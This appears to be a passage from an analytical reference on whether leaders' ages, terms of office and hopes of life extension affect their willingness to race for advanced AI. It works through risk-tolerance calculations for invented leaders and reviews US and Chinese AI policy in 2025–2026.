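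When Putin spoke at Russia's AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026, he gave other reasons for developing AI. He argued that Russia needs its own AI because foreign systems learn foreign values (Infox.ru, 2026), and that it should support the technology instead of trying to stop progress with bans (Life.ru, 2026). Longer life is not among the main points of the speech listed by Polina Shilova of Izvestia (2026), which are a new AI strategy up to 2036, the use of Russian models and better regulation.

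As of early December 2026, no ruler appears to have publicly cited longer life, for himself or anyone else, as a reason to race for advanced AI. A ruler with this motive would have good reason to hide it, since citizens would resent risking extinction for his sake. Silence is therefore only weak evidence that the motive is absent, but attributing it to a ruler without other evidence would be speculation.

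### Why hoping for a longer life could make a ruler careful

A ruler who expects to live for a long time has more to lose. Suppose death is the only serious threat to an old autocrat's rule, with an average risk of 10% a year, and he discounts the future at 2% a year. His office is then worth about 8 years of benefit to him. If he comes to believe that new treatments will cut the risk to 1%, its value rises to about 33 years, and the weight he gives to a disaster ten years away rises from 0.30 to 0.74. That belief gives him more reason to avoid a nuclear war, whether or not the treatments ever arrive.

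The same belief can make him more careful about AI. If a man of 75 expects ordinary medicine to give him 30 more years than the life table does, he has about 41 years to lose. An AI that would add another 20 then justifies a risk of 33%, compared with 64% if he expected only the 11 or so years in the life table. If he thinks ordinary research will give him as many extra years as AI could, no risk is worth taking for the sake of longevity.

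People also lose less by waiting when mortality falls. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, when AI could be much safer, because most of them would still expect to be alive. He notes that a foreseeable improvement is enough to have this effect, even before anyone is treated.

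Putin's circle seems to expect progress on roughly this timescale. Vorontsova predicted that within 10 to 20 years the fear of death would push health services to "solve" the problem, according to TyposThes (2026). Putin turned 74 in October 2026, so if he lives about as long as the life-table estimate, a breakthrough in 10 years might come in time for him, but one in 20 years probably wouldn't. A ruler in this position can wait if he believes the earlier date, but he has a reason to look for something faster if he fears the later one.

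A ruler who wants AI for his own health needs it to arrive while he is alive, but his own country doesn't have to build it. Military superiority is worth most to whoever gets it first, whereas a cure for ageing found in California or Beijing would also work on a foreign president if he could buy, copy or steal it. If he expects a rival to develop the therapies within his lifetime, he gains little by racing, and he may want the rival to take more care, since a disaster there would kill him as well.

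This reasoning fails if he thinks the rival would withhold the treatment from him, as a ruler under sanctions might well think. The prospect of longer life also gives him a reason to oppose an international pause, because a pause would delay the therapies everywhere. A ruler could therefore do little to speed up his own country's AI but block every agreement to slow down the front-runners.

### Signs that longevity is affecting a decision

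The hope of a longer life pushes a ruler to rush AI only if he believes that AI could produce life-extending treatments within a few years of launch, that he would receive them, that nothing else would provide them in time, and that he might die waiting for safer AI. Putin and Xi's conversation about transplants does not show that either man holds any of these beliefs, so by itself it does not justify changing the estimate for either of them.

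The evidence would be stronger if a ruler moved money from ordinary ageing research into advanced AI, set a date for the medical results within his own likely lifetime, or told advisers that he personally did not have time to wait. Interest in longevity clinics is much weaker evidence, because many rich old men visit them without wanting to risk anyone's life.

A ruler's diagnosis matters more than his speeches for judging how much AI risk he would accept. In an earlier example, an eighty-year-old politician had a 3.1% yearly risk of death, which a heart condition tripled to 9.3%. If life after success would be very long and safety work cut the AI risk by a fifth each year, his self-interest would favor launching once the risk of disaster fell to 13% if he were healthy, but to 32% if he were ill. An analyst who learns of such an illness should find out whether the ruler believes AI could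 cure it, and who would have to agree before he could order a launch.

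## Judging a decision to race for advanced AI

Most of the evidence on leaders' time horizons comes from threats, crises and wars between states. A president who speeds up AI development may also be taking a high-stakes gamble, but that decision differs enough from war to affect how much of the evidence applies.

### How far the evidence from wars applies

A leader can often start a war with one order, but an AI race consists of many smaller decisions, and companies make several of them. In the United States, a company decides how large a model to train, how long to test it and when to release it. The president influences the pace through chip exports, power supplies, public money and testing rules. His time horizon has less effect on the race because he depends on people with time horizons of their own, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who are in their early forties.

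Splitting up the decision can also make everyone less careful. Besides cutting back on testing, developers in a race may avoid control methods that make a system slower or more expensive, as Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016). If twenty such decisions each carry a 0.5% risk of disaster, the combined risk is nearly 10%, but the leader may never face a single choice that looks dangerous enough to refuse. The last decision may also fall to a successor. Franklin Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb project in 1941 and died three months before the first test, which left Harry Truman to decide whether to use the bomb.

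The worst outcome of an AI race would kill the ruler too. General Galtieri lost the Falklands War and his office, but he lived for another twenty years. Truncated punishment, the limit on how much a failed gamble can hurt a leader who already expects to lose office, matters less when disaster would also kill him. The fear of losing office is therefore a weaker reason to race for AI than to go to war, unless the ruler expects his enemies to kill him if he falls. The evidence from wars is a better guide to lesser disasters that would leave the ruler alive, such as a cyberattack that an AI system makes possible.

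Gains from AI may also spread more widely than gains from war. A leader can expect to benefit from cheaper goods, as from a cure for ageing, even if another country develops advanced AI first, which weakens his reason to race. But if AI-based surveillance of his own population would end the danger of a coup, an insecure autocrat has the same reason to gamble on AI as on a war that would save him if he won.

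Finally, no race for advanced AI has finished, so researchers cannot compare leaders who raced with leaders who held back. This makes every estimate of the effect of a short horizon less certain, though not higher or lower. An analyst should expect the effects found for wars to run in the same direction for AI, but should not assume they are the same size. For example, leaders who face a high risk of regular removal start far fewer crises, which is a reason to expect some caution from them about AI, but not to halve the estimated chance that they will race.

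### Forecast dates and terms of office

A leader can enjoy the gains of an AI race in office only if they arrive before he leaves. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*. He means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg, meaning an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do.

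Donald Trump's last term ends on 20 January 2029. If Legg is right, Trump will probably have more than a year left in office when Minimal AGI arrives. Hassabis's forecast points to a period from October 2028 to October 2029, most of which falls under the next president.

The Chinese Communist Party holds a congress every five years, and the next is due in 2027, probably in the autumn. Xi Jinping has no term limit, so the congress need not end his time in power. But it is the obvious occasion for the party to give him another term or promote a successor, and an AI breakthrough at the end of 2027 would come too late to help him there.

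A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a much later median date, 2050, for AI that outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). This standard is far stricter than Legg's, which accounts for some of the gap. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before months of rapid progress.

Suppose that backing a race would lose a president one unit of support now, through higher electricity bills and anger about data centres. Winning would gain him five units if he were still in office. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of winning before he leaves, he expects to gain 2.5 units and goes ahead. If he thinks the chance is 5%, he expects to gain only 0.25 units and is better off staying out. A citizen who will live for decades more would also count a win that came after the president left office.

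If the dangers of AI, like its payoff, are decades away, an 80-year-old president has little selfish reason to fund safety research, so he is more likely to neglect AI than to race. He has the least to gain from a breakthrough shortly after he leaves office, because his successor would get the credit and he would still be alive to suffer a disaster.

All this depends on when the leader himself expects AGI to arrive. Its benefits would take longer, because doctors would have to test treatments and armies would have to build new weapons and learn to use them. A leader who has heard only that AGI is "two to three years" away may expect to enjoy gains that will arrive under someone else.

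### Three invented leaders

Bostrom's life-expectancy rule counts only years of life. To include power, the calculations here count a year in office as three ordinary years. The highest risk of disaster that a selfish leader would accept is then

limit = 1 − (value of the safer course / value of success).

In each case, disaster kills everyone, success makes every remaining year 10% better for everyone, and the safer course carries no risk. Success or disaster comes within months unless stated otherwise. People discount the future only for the chance that they won't live to see it. The years of life left come from the Social Security Administration's table. Figures for ages between the table's published rows are this reference's own estimates, based on the neighbouring rows.

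A citizen with 40 years left would accept a risk of up to 9% (1 − 40/44), because a 10% improvement would make those years worth 44. If that improvement were the only gain, a leader of any age would accept the same risk, because what he could gain and what he could lose both shrink in proportion to the years he has left. A leader's limit would differ only if success also changed his time in office, his reputation or the length of his life.

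The 79-year-old president is in his last term, with two years left in office and about nine years to live. If each year of life counts as 1 and each year in power adds 2, the safer course is worth 13 to him. Assume that success would come before he leaves office and that he values the credit for it as much as another year in power, or 3. Success is then worth 13 × 1.1 + 3, or 17.3, and his limit is 25%. If AI also gave him 20 more years of life, all in retirement, success would be worth 39.3 and his limit would be 67%.

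Without life extension, the highest risk the president would accept depends most on how much he values the credit for success. If success came six months after he left office and his successor took the credit, he would accept no more risk than the citizen. If he thought success would make him the greatest president in history, and valued that as much as ten years in power, his limit would be 71%. A strong enough wish for a place in history could therefore affect his decision as much as the hope of a longer life.

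The personalist ruler of 73 has no named successor, no safe way to retire and 12.7 years to live. If he has a 3% chance of being overthrown each year, he can expect to spend about ten of those years in power. If life after an overthrow would also be worth nothing to him, the safer course is worth 30. If AI ended the danger of overthrow, he would rule for all 12.7 years, success would be worth 41.9 and his limit would be 28%. If AI also gave him 20 more years of life, all in power, his limit would be 72%.

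His limit without life extension depends mostly on who would control the AI. If success left the danger of overthrow unchanged, he would accept only a 9% risk of disaster, the same as the citizen. If success gave his generals or a technology company enough power to double that danger, he could expect only eight years in power, and he should refuse to race even if there were no risk of disaster. How much he enjoys power makes no difference, because power is all he values in either case. A successor he loved would make him more careful. If he valued his son's remaining 40 years of life as much as the son did, his limit without life extension would fall from 28% to 19%.

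The prime minister of 50 faces an election in a year and has a 35% chance of winning another four-year term. He can expect to live another 29.9 years and spend 2.4 of them in office, so the safer course is worth 34.7. If success before the election doubled his chance of winning to 70%, it would be worth 41.3 and his limit would be 16%. If success also gave him 20 more years of life, his limit would be 45%.

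Apart from life extension, the date of AGI's arrival matters most to the prime minister. If Hassabis is right, AGI will not arrive before the election, and without life extension the prime minister has no more reason to race than the citizen. Even if success came in time and guaranteed his re-election, he would accept a risk of at most 21%, because he would lose thirty years of life if the gamble failed, whereas he could retire after losing a war.

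Announcing an AI project might tempt the leader more than the prospect of its success. Suppose promising a national project would raise his chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. The extra time in office would be worth 1.6 ordinary years to him, slightly more than he would lose from a 5% risk of disaster three years later. He might therefore start a dangerous project to win votes even if he expected nothing from the technology.

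The analysis so far has assumed that only racing brings life extension. Suppose instead that a slower, safe programme would bring all the same benefits five years later. By then the president would no longer be in office to take the credit, and the prime minister's election would be over. The last column shows the limits in that case.

| Person | No life extension | 20 more years, only by racing | 20 more years either way, but five years later on the safer course |
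|---|---|---|---|
| President, 79 | 25% | 67% | 25% |
| Personalist ruler, 73 | 28% | 72% | 23% |
| Prime minister, 50 | 16% | 45% | 7% |
| Citizen with 40 years left | 9% | 39% | 1% |

When a leader hopes to live longer, his decision depends most on what he expects from the safer course. A citizen who will almost certainly live another five years gains almost nothing by racing, while a president with only a 72% chance of living that long would accept a 25% risk of killing everyone.

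The percentages depend on invented values, so the gap between each leader and the citizen matters more than any single figure. That gap almost closes if racing is the only way people could gain the 1,400 years of life that Bostrom describes.

### What the two governments have done

The US government has mostly favoured speed. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed for faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). That November he launched the Genesis Mission, which puts the government's scientific data on one platform for research with AI. Fortune (2025) described it as part of his effort to make AI the engine of the country's economic future.

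In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on vetting advanced models because he worried that it could weaken America's lead in technology, Newsday reported. Under the version he signed on 2 June, the government can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the companies agree. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that officials are not allowed to treat the scheme as a licensing requirement.

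On 12 September Amodei urged the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", as AsiaOne reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said some guardrails were possible but named none.

China's leaders have also pushed for rapid adoption of AI, while speaking more often of shared rules. In July 2025 China proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, and a month later its State Council set targets for using AI widely across the economy by 2027. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he said AI should always stay "under human control". Earlier that day, Trump had written that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

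After that visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reports that Trump said that day that he would not allow strong regulation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders also agreed to keep humans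 involved in major military decisions. Three days before the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

### Rivalry, growth and advisers

Rivalry with China explains most of American AI policy, regardless of Trump's age or the fact that this is his last term. He has repeatedly cited the lead over China as his reason. A leader can use a rival as an excuse, but people with longer time horizons make the same argument. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, is 54 and has no term limit. He told reporters in September that AI needed some guardrails, but that losing the American lead would threaten national security.

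Rivalry could also explain why Xi talks more about shared rules. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in AI chips. A country that is behind has more to gain from an agreement that slows the front-runner, whatever the age of its ruler.

Age alone explains very little. In October 2023 Joe Biden, then 80, ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump, then 78, revoked that order in January 2025. Their parties and advisers differed far more than their ages. Tenure might have played some part, since Biden could still run again in 2023 and Trump now cannot. But in February 2019, when he was 72 and could still seek another term, Trump had already signed an order on keeping American leadership in AI.

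The hope of economic growth could also lead a president of any age to favour speed. Trump has continued to back data centres while politicians in both parties distance themselves from the projects and many towns try to block them. This is the best evidence that being in his last term matters, because he no longer has to face the voters who object. But he may back data centres simply because he believes the country needs them to grow and to stay ahead of China.

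In about seven weeks during the autumn, Trump went from rejecting cooperation on AI safety to accepting minimum guardrails. The time he could expect to live and stay in office hardly changed in those weeks, so it can't explain the shift, but his advisers' beliefs might. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States and China would go on competing but should share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nobody outside the White House can be sure that Bessent persuaded Trump.

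Leaders' time horizons may still play a part. Rivalry, the hope of growth and a last term that ends soon after the forecast dates could all push a president towards speed, so analysts can't tell from his preference for speed which of them influenced him. For now, they have no good reason to change their estimates of what Trump or Xi will do about AI because of either leader's time horizon.

### Signs for and against a horizon effect

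The most useful signs are those that rivalry and growth would not also produce.

| What to watch | Points to a horizon effect | Counts against one |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | The leader wants results just before his term or likely lifetime ends | He sets dates by test results or a rival's progress |
| Changes of policy | He speeds up after a diagnosis, a coup plot or a collapse in the polls | He speeds up after a rival's breakthrough |
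| Offers to slow down | He refuses even when he could verify that the rival had slowed | He accepts, although the gains would then come after his time |
| Safety work | He cuts work that would pay off only under his successors | He pays for it |
| Allies and successors | Younger allies who share his view of the rival want more caution | They want the same speed |
| Earlier record | He began to hurry when his horizon shortened | He wanted the same speed when he expected many more years |

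A leader's change of policy after a medical diagnosis would be especially revealing. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who care little about the later years of their lives might want to postpone superintelligence until they are "at death's door". A ruler with that preference could support careful testing for years, then drop it within weeks of learning that he had cancer. An outside analyst might see only the sudden hurry, so an unexplained reversal is a reason to look for news about the ruler's health.

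A deadline set before the leader leaves office is weaker evidence, because elected leaders also like to finish bridges and railways before they leave. It is stronger evidence if the leader keeps to it after his own experts have asked for a delay.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a leader's time horizon is driving his AI policy, then sees a sign that would be three times as likely if it were than if it were not. The chance rises to 25%. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 50%, but only if the two signs are independent. A deadline and the dismissal of an adviser who objected to it are not independent, so they should count as one sign.

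Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If Trump accepted a limit on AI that inspectors could check and that would probably delay the main gains until after January 2029, that would be good evidence against a horizon effect. A refusal would be much weaker evidence for one, because a 50-year-old president who feared losing the lead to China might also refuse.
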